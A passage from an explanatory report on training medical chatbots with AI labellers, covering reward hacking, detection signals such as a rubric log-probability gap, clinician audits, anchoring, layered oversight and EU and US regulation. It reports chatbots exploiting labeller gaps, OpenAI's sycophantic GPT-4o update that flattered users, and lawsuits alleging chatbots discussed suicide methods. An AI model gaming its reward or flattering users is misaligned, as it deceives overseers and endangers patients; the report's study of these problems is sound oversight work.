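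In this arrangement, the doctor, patient and reward model can all be wrong together without any drop in reward. If Qwen3-8B doesn't associate swollen lips with lisinopril, the doctor is unlikely to ask about new medicines. A patient who answers only what the doctor asks won't mention the tablets, and a reward model with the same gap won't penalise the missing question.

Doctor-R1's reward relied partly on outside information. The reward model checked the chatbot's conclusion against each case's known diagnosis, and one of the eight qualities was agreement with standards supplied by experts. This may help explain why training worked as well as it did. The chatbot's score on 500 HealthBench cases rose from 25.1 to 36.3 with GPT-4.1 as grader, and two physicians rated its conversations about as highly as those of a much larger medical model.

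Evidence for the reward model itself is weak. On 40 cases, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 with GPT-4.1's and only 0.24 with the physicians'. Lai and colleagues describe this as moderately high, but with so few cases, 0.24 is compatible with no relationship.

The evidence for the safety veto has a similar problem. Lai and colleagues report that removing it raised the rate of safety violations from 0.8% to 1.8%, or from four replies to nine in 500 cases. The evaluator they used in training also counted these violations, so an unsafe reply that it missed during training would probably have been left out of the count. They acknowledge that an AI judge's scores are only proxies for human expertise.

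### Remedies and their gaps

A stronger labeller is the remedy with the best evidence. In the Scale AI study it prevented the growth in wrong credits and roughly halved the decline in overall quality, but it couldn't penalise faults that the rubric left out. It also costs more. Yang and colleagues put the price of their stronger judge at 20 times that of GPT-4o-mini, so they used it only for periodic checks. A labeller has to judge every practice reply, and in these experiments the chatbot wrote 16 per prompt at each step.

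A panel of different models removes mistakes that only one of them makes. But models tend to make the same mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges are worth only about two independent votes. By the usual formula for correlated votes, that implies a correlation of about 0.44 between their errors. Pakull and colleagues suspect that many models prefer machine-written text, and a majority vote would not remove a preference that most of the panel shared. Giving credit only when every model agrees would reduce wrong credits further, but the chatbot would also lose more rewards that it deserved.

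Early stopping limits the damage once the chatbot has begun to exploit the labeller. It requires a signal other than the training reward, such as a stronger judge's verdict every 20 or 25 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no other judge. They showed the chatbot the rubric, had it write replies, and measured how probable the same chatbot would have found those replies without the rubric:

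gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the chatbot learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In each of the four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. However, the gap can't reveal a bad rubric. Under the strong labeller, it kept shrinking until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

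Software can also search the training logs for suspicious changes. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compared early and late replies without access to the unbiased scores. It located the start of exploitation in all six runs, usually within the range they had calculated. Every run contained exploitation of a single planted bias, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or whether it could distinguish several biases at once.

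The drift penalty is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. The Scale AI runs already had one, with β at 0.01. At that strength, a reply that becomes a thousand times as likely as under the starting model loses about 0.07 points of reward, while reply F gains 0.62 when the labeller wrongly credits the compound criterion. A larger β would hold back the exploitation but also useful changes, because the penalty depends only on how far the chatbot has moved from the starting model.

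Revising the rubric during training, as in *Baichuan-M3*, addresses gaps that a stronger labeller can't. Mahmoud and colleagues also suggest adding more criteria for unwanted content, but they didn't test this. Revision comes only after the chatbot has started to show a fault and somebody has noticed it. The same labeller then applies the new criterion and may misapply it like the old ones.

Yang and colleagues tried a method that uses fewer resources and leaves the rubric's wording unchanged. At each training step they dropped a random 30% to 50% of the criteria, so that no single shortcut earned a reward every time. For the 8-billion-parameter chatbot, the stronger judge's average score late in training was as high as 30.1%, compared with 28.2% without dropping. The score still fell from its peak, and the smallest model gained nothing when half the criteria were dropped. Random dropping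 is also risky for emergencies, because a kind reply that omits "go to the emergency department" can get full marks in any step that drops that criterion. A developer would have to exempt such criteria from dropping.

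## Deciding which labels clinicians must still supply

A stronger AI labeller makes reward hacking less likely, but developers can't use its own verdicts to check whether it is right. Clinicians can check, but they have time to read only a tiny fraction of what a chatbot writes during training, so developers have to decide which labels to ask them for.

### Three systems between all-human and all-AI labelling

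AMIE, a Google research system designed to consult with patients by text chat, learned from both human and AI preferences. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) trained its reward model on six sets of preference pairs.

| What each pair contains | Pairs | How the better one was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Two replies in a consultation | 470 | Clinical experts |
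| AMIE's and an expert's plan for a cardiology case | 1,473 | Expert's plan wins by default |
| AMIE's and an expert's plan for a breast cancer case | 100 | Expert's plan wins by default |
| Two replies in a consultation | 2,184 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Two explanations of an exam answer | 191 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Two summaries of a clinical text | 65 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |

Human preferences account for 2,043 of the 4,483 pairs, or 46%, but in 1,573 of those the expert's plan counts as better by default. The paper describes a person comparing the two replies only for the remaining 470 pairs, about a tenth of the total.

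A default like this can mislead the reward model, because the experts' cardiology plans were shorter and more specific than AMIE's. The team therefore rewrote AMIE's plans in the experts' style, so that the reward model couldn't simply learn to prefer brevity. The human-labelled consultations covered 464 common conditions, and the AI-labelled ones added 628 uncommon conditions, for which the team had no human-labelled consultations to compare.

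Relying on experts for the management plans was probably wise. In a separate test, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose generated plans over human-written ones 75% to 95% of the time. Palepu and colleagues attributed this to AI judges' known bias toward machine-written text, though the quality of the plans may explain some of it. In a blinded trial with 100 cases, specialists judged AMIE's management reasoning no worse than that of 21 primary care physicians, and its choice of treatments more precise. The trial tested the finished system, so it can't show what either kind of label contributed.

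PrivMedChat treats doctors' existing replies as the preferred ones instead of collecting new labels, so what the chatbot learns depends heavily on the rejected replies. It uses a "non-expert" model to write these, with instructions to give concise, high-level guidance and avoid detailed diagnosis. It then filters out very short answers, refusals, repetitive text and any pair whose two replies are too similar in meaning.

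The resulting pairs mostly contrast specific advice with general advice, rather than good advice with bad. If a hurried doctor had told the woman with swollen lips to switch tablets and come in on Monday, and the "non-expert" had told her to get emergency care, the doctor's reply would still count as better. The similarity filter may also discard the most instructive pairs, since it would score two replies that differ only in "now" and "tomorrow" as almost identical. The paper's pseudocode describes a different procedure, in which an AI evaluator picks the best and worst of several generated replies.

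Clinicians can also label a small set of conversations that a developer uses only to choose the AI judge. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, did this for a chatbot that offers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. Two CBT practitioners checked 116 simulated conversations for four safety failures and scored 11 skills from 0 to 6 on a standard scale for assessing therapists. The team then compared ratings from three language models with the practitioners' ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the practitioners most closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.56, so the team chose it as the judge.

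The judge then scored 17,920 practice conversations, about 150 times as many as the practitioners had rated, at an estimated cost of $576. The practitioners later rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after it, without knowing which were which. The average skill score they gave rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the judge's 0.16 and 0.59. An outside clinician who rated 20 of the sessions found a similar improvement.

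The judge was less reliable on safety. The practitioners saw a failure to deal with a crisis in 26 of the 116 conversations, and the judge missed five of these. With so few cases, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 39%. After training, the average rate of safety failures was 13% by the judge's labels and 20% by the practitioners'.

The penalty for each failure was also small. Ignoring a crisis reduced the chatbot's reward by 0.1 points, the same as losing 0.6 of the six points for a single skill. The researchers tried larger penalties, but these made training unstable.

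### Correcting the AI's figures with clinicians' labels

A clinician-labelled sample can also correct the judge's results. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse a method for this called prediction-powered inference. It takes the AI's average over a large set of *N* replies and adds the average gap between clinicians and the AI on *n* further replies that both have labelled:

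corrected figure = average AI label on N replies + average of (clinician label − AI label) on n replies

Suppose an AI labeller accepts 78% of 20,000 replies. On another 500, drawn at random from the same source, it accepts 80% and clinicians accept 71%. The AI's rate on those 500 is nine points too high, so the corrected figure for acceptance is 0.78 + (0.71 − 0.80) = 0.69.

This removes the AI's average bias, however large, as long as the clinicians are right and the 500 replies are a random sample. Many developers skip this step. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat an AI judge's verdicts as true or apply rules of thumb.

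The precision of the result depends on how erratically the AI and the clinicians differ:

variance = (variance of AI labels) / N + (variance of the differences) / n

Of the 500 replies, the AI accepted 65 that clinicians rejected and rejected 20 that clinicians accepted. The variance of the differences between AI and clinician labels is 85/500 − 0.09², or 0.162. Dividing by 500 gives the variance of the average difference, 0.00032, and the 20,000 AI labels add only 0.00001. The corrected 69% therefore has a margin of error of about 3.6 points.

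With clinicians' labels alone, the variance would be 0.71 × 0.29 / n, and the same precision would take roughly 620 labels. The 20,000 AI labels therefore save about 120 clinician labels, or six hours of work at three minutes per label.

A weighted average of the corrected 69% and the clinicians' own 71% is slightly more precise. The best weight on the corrected figure here is 0.62, which gives an estimate of 69.8%, about as precise as one based on 720 clinician labels.

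### Why AI labels rarely save more than half the work

More AI labels would hardly help. Dorner and colleagues prove that even an unlimited supply can multiply the value of each human label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the true ones. In the example ρ² is 0.32, so the ceiling is 1.46.

Their main theorem is that the ceiling is at most two if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the chatbot's replies are acceptable. AI labels can then save at most half of the human ones.

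The theorem assumes yes-or-no verdicts, a judge that is right at least half the time, and correct human labels drawn uniformly at random. It covers every correction that is unbiased on average and ignores the content of individual replies. For graded AI scores, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit only for prediction-powered inference.

The theorem doesn't cover the 500 replies, because the AI agrees with clinicians on 83% of them, which is higher than the 71% that are acceptable. A more general version of the result would allow a factor of up to 3.4 here, but the AI's verdicts give only 1.46. In the paper's tests with yes-or-no scores, on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one.

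AI labels can further reduce the number of physician labels needed when judging a reply is easier than writing one. The labeller that checked the Mayo Clinic's chatbot could compare replies with approved guidance. It agreed with physicians on whether the reply was right in 93% of exchanges, and 72% of the replies were right. By the formula, using its verdicts could make each physician label as useful as about 3.4 labels without them.

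AI labels help little when dangerous replies are rare. If one reply in 200 is dangerous, a labeller that flags 90% of dangerous replies and 5% of acceptable ones has a ρ² of only 0.07. Even unlimited AI labels would then help no more than 7.5% extra clinician labels.

The main obstacle is uniform random sampling, and a developer can abandon it without biasing the result. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of online conversations, selects the most informative comments for human labelling more often and adjusts the weights to compensate. The estimate stays unbiased however bad the AI labeller is, provided every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Clinicians could read every flagged reply and a random tenth of the rest, and count each dangerous reply from that tenth ten times.

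All of this helps estimate how good a chatbot is, but it doesn't correct the labels used for training. If the 500 replies are typical, the AI has wrongly accepted about 2,600 of the 20,000, and the corrected average doesn't show which ones. The theorem also doesn't establish how many human labels are enough to train a good chatbot.

### What to do when clinicians disagree

These calculations treat the clinicians' verdict as correct, which is a problem when clinicians disagree. Surface features of a reply hardly predict whether they will, so a developer usually discovers a disagreement only after several clinicians have labelled the same reply. The developer can then average the labels, drop the reply or keep each clinician's label.

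Averaging removes information about how far apart the scores were, so the chatbot can't learn from the disagreement. A median can also hide one annotator's warning. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI decisions, rates the severity of new problems by the median of three annotators' scores and counts a severity of 2 or more as new harm. If one annotator gives a 2 and the other two see no problem, the median is zero and the problem isn't counted as new harm.

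If an item is dropped from the reward, the chatbot learns nothing about it, and its behaviour on that item will depend on what else is rewarded. Huang and colleagues left two of the 11 therapy skills out of the reward because the practitioners agreed too little on them. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.23 for guided discovery, which means helping patients reach their own conclusions, and 0.35 for applying CBT techniques. Both skills are arguably central to the therapy. The cut-off was also rather arbitrary, since interpersonal effectiveness stayed in at 0.37 and only about 23 of the conversations had been rated by both practitioners.

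The chatbot's scores on the dropped skills rose anyway, from 0.11 to 0.75 for guided discovery and from 0.07 to 0.63 for CBT techniques. Related skills may improve together, or the AI judge that produced these scores may have rated the chatbot's responses as a whole rather than each skill separately. The practitioners agreed too little on these skills for their ratings to be a firm check on the judge.

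Training on the share of clinicians who prefer each reply preserves the spread in their judgments. If three out of five prefer one reply, its label is 0.6, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A majority label of 1 would keep pushing the gap upwards as if the case were clear. Evenly split pairs are also useful, because a label of 0.5 pulls the two rewards together and trains the chatbot not to strongly favour either reply. If such a pair is dropped, the other pairs determine the gap.

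Using the share of clinicians who preferred a reply as its label seems the best default for matters of taste and clinical style, but it is risky for safety. A label of 0.8 could mean that four clinicians liked the warmer reply and the fifth noticed that it recommends a dangerous dose. Clinicians should discuss such cases before they are used in training. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) lists simple slips, bias and differences of judgement among the reasons experienced clinicians label the same thing differently, and discussion can at least correct the slips.

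### Where clinicians' time is best spent

A developer with 200 hours of clinicians' time can get 4,000 labels at three minutes each. If one reply in 200 is dangerous, a random sample of 4,000 replies would include only about 20 dangerous ones.

Starting with the rubric makes more sense because the labeller applies each criterion to every reply it covers, so correcting one badly worded line can change thousands of labels. Clinicians also need time set aside for dangerous cases. If three clinicians each judge 300 replies collected for this purpose, the work takes 45 hours.

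Audits take up much of the remaining time. Reading 500 random replies takes 25 hours, and one audit isn't enough because the AI judge's bias depends on which chatbot it is judging. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 83% agreement could overrate one chatbot by up to 17 points and underrate another by up to 17. A correction calculated for one version of a chatbot may therefore be wrong for the next. Four audits during training would take 100 hours and leave 55 for the rubric and disputed cases. The exact split is a matter of judgement, but the developer would learn more from almost any split of this kind than from 4,000 scattered labels.

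### When clinicians see the AI's label first

Showing clinicians the AI's label and asking them to confirm or correct it may save time, but it risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

The clearest medical evidence comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned categories to 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers had made up the AI and its errors, so the size of the effect may be different with a real product.

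Other studies have found similar effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they had been without help. It also reports that showing the AI's reasons doesn't reliably prevent this. Outside medicine, *The LLM Effect* (2024) found that expert annotators' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions.

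Anchoring would also bias the statistical correction. Suppose the clinicians who read the 500 replies see the AI's verdict first and go along with it in half the cases where they would have disagreed. The AI's apparent overestimate then falls from nine points to 4.5, and the corrected figure rises from 69% to 73.5%. Measured agreement rises from 83% to 91.5%, and the margin of error shrinks from 3.6 points to 2.6. The higher agreement and smaller margin make the audit look better, but its interval no longer includes 69%.

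A reference standard with the same errors as the AI can also hide the problem. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students label 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without help from an AI model trained on labels from the same public collection. Measured against the collection's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images and found 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, measured against the panel's grades, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance. The panel members often disagreed before they discussed the images, so their grades are open to dispute too.

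*Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of anchoring in a medical task. Two pathologists extracted facts from 893 pathology reports with AI labels already filled in, and from 196 of the same reports without them. Their agreement with each other hardly changed, with an average difference in kappa of 0.015, but this tests anchoring less directly than comparing their labels with the AI's. The task was also factual. A pathologist can check a tumour's grade in the report, whereas nothing on the page settles whether a reply to a patient is safe enough.

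None of these experiments had clinicians judge chatbot replies, so the size of the effect in that task is unknown. A developer could measure it with the design used in *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, in which three senior eye specialists marked lesions first without AI outlines and later with them. Some medical teams accept the risk without measuring it. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes an eye-imaging project that always shows clinicians the AI's label first, and acknowledges that nobody has properly studied how often clinicians confirm a wrong label.

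The safest precaution is to have clinicians record their own verdict before they see the AI's. Baltay and colleagues built this into their software, and *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* has annotators write any correction before they read one drafted by a model. If clinicians revise a verdict after seeing the AI's, the developer should keep both versions and use only the first to calculate agreement or correct the AI's figures. Disagreeing should also take no more effort than agreeing. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a non-medical experiment, people corrected fewer AI errors when they had to supply the right label for each one they marked as wrong.

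## Responsibility and human oversight when labelling is automated

Even a careful audit covers only a few hundred of a chatbot's training labels, so clinicians do not see most of them before training. Developers often respond that people still oversee the system, but oversight can mean very different things.

| What people oversee | When | What they can catch | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
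| The labels | Before and during training | Faulty criteria, and bad habits the chatbot is starting to learn | Problems that arise only with real patients |
| The decision to release | After training | Poor overall performance and common dangers | Rare failures, and faults that the tests share with the labels |
| The live conversation | While patients use the chatbot | A mistake with one particular patient | Missing questions, and patterns spread over many conversations |

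A clinician who corrects a labelling criterion before training can change how the chatbot responds to every patient with the same symptoms, whereas correcting a live reply helps only one.

### What disappears with the clinician's label

People who compare replies all day notice things they weren't asked to rate, but an AI labeller rates replies only on the criteria in its instructions. In Scale AI's experiment, the average reply nearly tripled in length during training, which anyone who read a dozen replies from each stage would have noticed.

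Something similar happened with labels that came from people in April 2025, when an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. It explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

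Before the release, automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The episode suggests that human readers can notice a problem that the scores miss, though this helps only if someone with the power to stop the release listens to them. It is not a reason to replace AI labels with users' ratings.

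A clinician can also be held accountable for a judgement. If a psychiatrist prefers a reply that never asks about suicide, the developer can ask why, and stop using that psychiatrist's labels if the answer is poor. An AI labeller can explain its judgements too, but DeLucia and colleagues found that its reasons often differed from the clinician's even when their judgements matched.

The loss of responsibility from automating labels is easy to exaggerate, because developers usually pool the labels of many paid raters. None of the 262 physicians who helped create HealthBench is accountable for what a chatbot later tells a patient. A developer who automates the labels could make responsibility clearer by having a named clinician sign the rubric and a named manager accept the automated labeller's measured error rate.

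The remaining loss concerns clinical values. Psychiatrists A and C wanted different things from a chatbot, and measurement can't settle whose view the chatbot should follow. Unless clinicians decide, the outcome will depend on the labeller's existing preferences. Clinicians can state their decision in the rubric without labelling thousands of replies, so this loss is probably the easiest to avoid.

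### Can later checks make up for it?

Defenders of automated labelling usually argue that later checks will catch its errors. Suppose that each kind of oversight misses 20% of dangerous faults, independently of the others. Then 0.8% of faults get past all three (0.2³), and 4% get through if only the last two are used. Removing the clinicians from labelling would therefore let through five times as many faults, but a developer might accept that if the faults were rare to begin with.

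However, the misses are unlikely to be independent. If the developer tests the finished chatbot with the same model and rubric used to label its training data, the test will repeat many of the labeller's mistakes and leave out any criterion that nobody thought to include in the rubric.

Omissions cause the most trouble for output filters, which check each reply before the patient sees it. A filter can block a harmful prescription because the dangerous dose is in the text, but it has nothing to block when the chatbot fails to ask a question.

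In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot on an AI labeller's rubric scores. It did much better than the untrained version, but it still omitted at least one critical question in 60.6% of simulated interviews and under-triaged 12.9% of deliberately difficult cases.

One of the simulated patients in *ResidencyRL*, by Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), closely resembles the woman with swollen lips. She is 33, has mild hypertension and suspects an allergy. If the chatbot asks about medicines, she mentions only "a blood pressure pill", and she names it only if asked directly. A chatbot that doesn't ask may recommend an antihistamine, and a filter that checks only this reply will classify it as ordinary allergy advice.

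A more elaborate filter could check the whole conversation for missing questions, but it would need a list of questions to look for, and that list could easily have the same gaps as the labeller's rubric.

### A physician who approves all advice

A human reviewer can notice a missing question without a list. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Google's AMIE that interviews the patient but may not give individual medical advice. A second AI agent checks every message for such advice and rewrites the message if necessary. AMIE then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient, and a physician edits them and decides whether to send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

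Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with AMIE, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as AMIE. Experienced primary care physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had conducted the interview, and a separate group of physicians rated the results.

The reviewing physicians approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. They approved messages from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the same rate, and those from the early-career physicians in 80% of scenarios. Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, though the reviewers found the work demanding.

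It is less clear that the review improved the advice. The reviewers thought about 40% of the sections they read needed clinically significant changes. But the independent raters judged that the reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The raters approved of the reviewer's decision in just half of AMIE's cases, and they usually objected to the editing. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have had different purposes in mind for the notes. The result also fits how often clinicians disagree about chatbot replies in general.

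The interviews left gaps as well. Each scenario came with ten "red flag" questions, and AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average, so it missed three or four per patient. Some omissions are expected, because a good clinician wouldn't ask every question on such a list. The two groups of clinicians covered fewer than AMIE did (40.0% and 51.7%). The reviewers asked for a follow-up consultation in only four scenarios, but several wanted a way to contact the patient directly, which the software didn't offer.

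The rule against giving advice also depends on labels. The team tuned the checking agent on earlier dialogues that medical students had labelled. Three raters judged whether each of 1,309 dialogue turns contained individual advice, and they agreed on 80% of them.

Delayed approval would also be dangerous for the woman with swollen lips. Under the study's definition, telling her to go to the emergency department seems to count as individual advice, and she can't wait for a physician to read the note. Such a system needs an exception for emergencies, which the chatbot then has to recognise without help.

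### A physician who watches every conversation

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried live supervision with real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic first chatted with AMIE, which asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. A physician watched every chat on a shared screen and was to stop it if there was a risk of harm, if AMIE seriously upset the patient, or if the patient asked to stop.

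No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 conversations but, by the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true rate of stops as high as about 3%. The patients were also at fairly low risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

The supervisors stepped in with a remark three times. One remark asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected a date. The first two filled gaps of a kind that an output filter would probably miss. But each conversation needed a physician's full attention, so this arrangement saves no physician time. Alan, a French health company, uses a slightly less demanding version in which a doctor rates each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes.

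The clinicians who saw the patients afterwards were supposed to receive the transcript before the visit. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported not having had a chance to read it. The main reason was probably practical, since research staff had to email the transcripts. Still, a safety argument that relies on someone reviewing the transcript later should include how often that review takes place.

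AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients in the analysis. Physicians who rated the care plans without knowing their source found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and the clinicians', but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

The study did not test AI labelling. Its system ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro without medical fine-tuning, and Brodeur and colleagues improved its instructions using feedback from clinicians and simulated conversations. Halfway through, they switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the 100 conversations therefore came from two different models.

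### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for training data and for human oversight, and both apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The data rules, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, require developers to manage annotation and labelling properly, state what the data are supposed to measure, and look for biases that could affect people's health. The data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The article has no rule on who should do the labelling, so a developer may use a language model.

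Article 10 also refers to data sets. A file of 10,000 preference pairs is clearly a data set, but it is less obvious how the article applies to scores that an AI labeller produces during training and nobody keeps.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out oversight rules for when the system is in use. People must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A developer could meet these rules without a clinician reading any of the training labels.

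Neither article applies yet. An amending law postponed the high-risk rules and was in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, so a chatbot generally has to make clear to users that it is an AI.

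Detailed guidance is also late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a medical chatbot counts as high-risk under the product rules if it is a medical device that needs an outside conformity assessment. Most AI medical devices need one. A general chatbot that answers health questions, or a wellness app whose maker claims no medical purpose, is normally not high-risk under these rules, even if people use it for the same problems.

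The rules for medical devices may change again before they apply. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), the Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt these devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, while keeping the power to add specific rules later. The May 2026 deal on the amending law kept the requirements, and MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) expressed the industry's disappointment. But the proposal was part of a wider revision of the device rules, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote on that revision in December.

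### US regulators and state laws

In the United States, too, regulation depends largely on what the maker says a product is for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose or treat disease. Federal law exempts some decision-support software, but only when it supports health professionals, so a chatbot that diagnoses patients directly doesn't qualify. Low-risk wellness products are largely free of FDA oversight.

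The FDA had not yet authorised any mental health devices based on generative AI when its advisers met to discuss them in November 2025. The agency's draft guidance of January 2025 for AI-enabled devices asked makers to describe how they annotated their data and what expertise the annotators had. Makers who followed it would disclose any labelling done by AI, which the draft does not forbid.

Several states have passed laws on therapy chatbots, and most of these laws govern what the chatbot may do or claim. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI therapy without a licensed professional. Licensed therapists there may use AI for support tasks, but it may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and a therapist must approve any treatment plan it drafts. Nevada prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care. California requires operators of companion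 chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

Utah comes closest to regulating how companies develop these chatbots. Its 2025 law offers makers of mental health chatbots a legal defence if, among other conditions, they have a written policy describing how licensed therapists take part in development and review. Reviewing a rubric could presumably count as taking part.

None of these European or American rules requires training labels to come from clinicians. The strictest, in Illinois, effectively requires a clinician to be involved in therapy, but a company can still train the software that supports that clinician entirely on AI labels.

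### Lawsuits over self-harm

The best-known court cases concern general and companion chatbots rather than medical ones. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026.

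The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that the company cut short its safety testing to release GPT-4o sooner. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help. Seven more suits against the company followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

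No publicly known case of harm, in court or elsewhere, has been traced to labels made by AI. This is only weak evidence that such labels are safe. Families can usually recover the conversations, but the training records belong to the company, and a chatbot's behaviour results from many stages of training. Showing that a particular set of labels taught the chatbot not to ask a question would be hard even with full access, and impossible without records of the labelling.

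### What a developer should record

The AI Act's list of technical documentation is a useful starting point, even for developers outside its scope. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, this documentation covers the origin of the data, the labelling procedures, what the system is designed to optimise, and any outside tools or pre-trained systems used in development. The last item would include another company's model used as a labeller. Responsible persons must date and sign the test reports. *TechOps* (2025) provides templates for this kind of documentation.

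But a developer could describe its "labelling procedures" in a sentence, and an outsider would learn little from it. The table shows a more useful record, with invented entries, for a chatbot that handles messages like the one about lisinopril.

| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Who wrote and approved the rubric | A language model drafted it; two named emergency physicians corrected 31 of 120 criteria and signed version 4 |
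| Which model applied it | Exact model version, full instructions and settings; not the same model family as the chatbot |
| Agreement on emergency advice | Kappa 0.78 between clinicians, 0.74 between labeller and clinicians |
| Agreement on empathy | Kappa 0.41 between clinicians, 0.52 between labeller and clinicians |
| Missed dangers | 4 of 300 dangerous replies (95% interval 0.4% to 3.4%); all four failed to ask about current medicines |
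| Human checks | Clinicians read 500 random replies at each of four stages and gave their verdicts before seeing the labeller's |
| Changes over time | Version 5 separates "stop the tablets" from "go to the emergency department"; team repeated all tests |
| Decision to release | Name of the person who decided, the objections raised, and the reasons for overruling them |

The record should include the replies in which dangers were missed, with patients' details removed, because a count alone doesn't show whether the mistakes are related. Four failures to ask about medicines would be more worrying than four unrelated slips, since training can teach a model to repeat a consistent mistake.

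Changes deserve the same care, since a new labeller, a reworded criterion or a new chatbot version can each invalidate the old agreement figures. Recording objections matters because the scores alone would have made OpenAI's sycophantic update look ready for release.

Under the AI Act, this documentation goes to regulators and assessment bodies on request, not to the public. Developers can still choose to publish their labelling data, as Spring Health did for VERA-MH. Publishing is much easier when the conversations are simulated, because they contain no private patient information.
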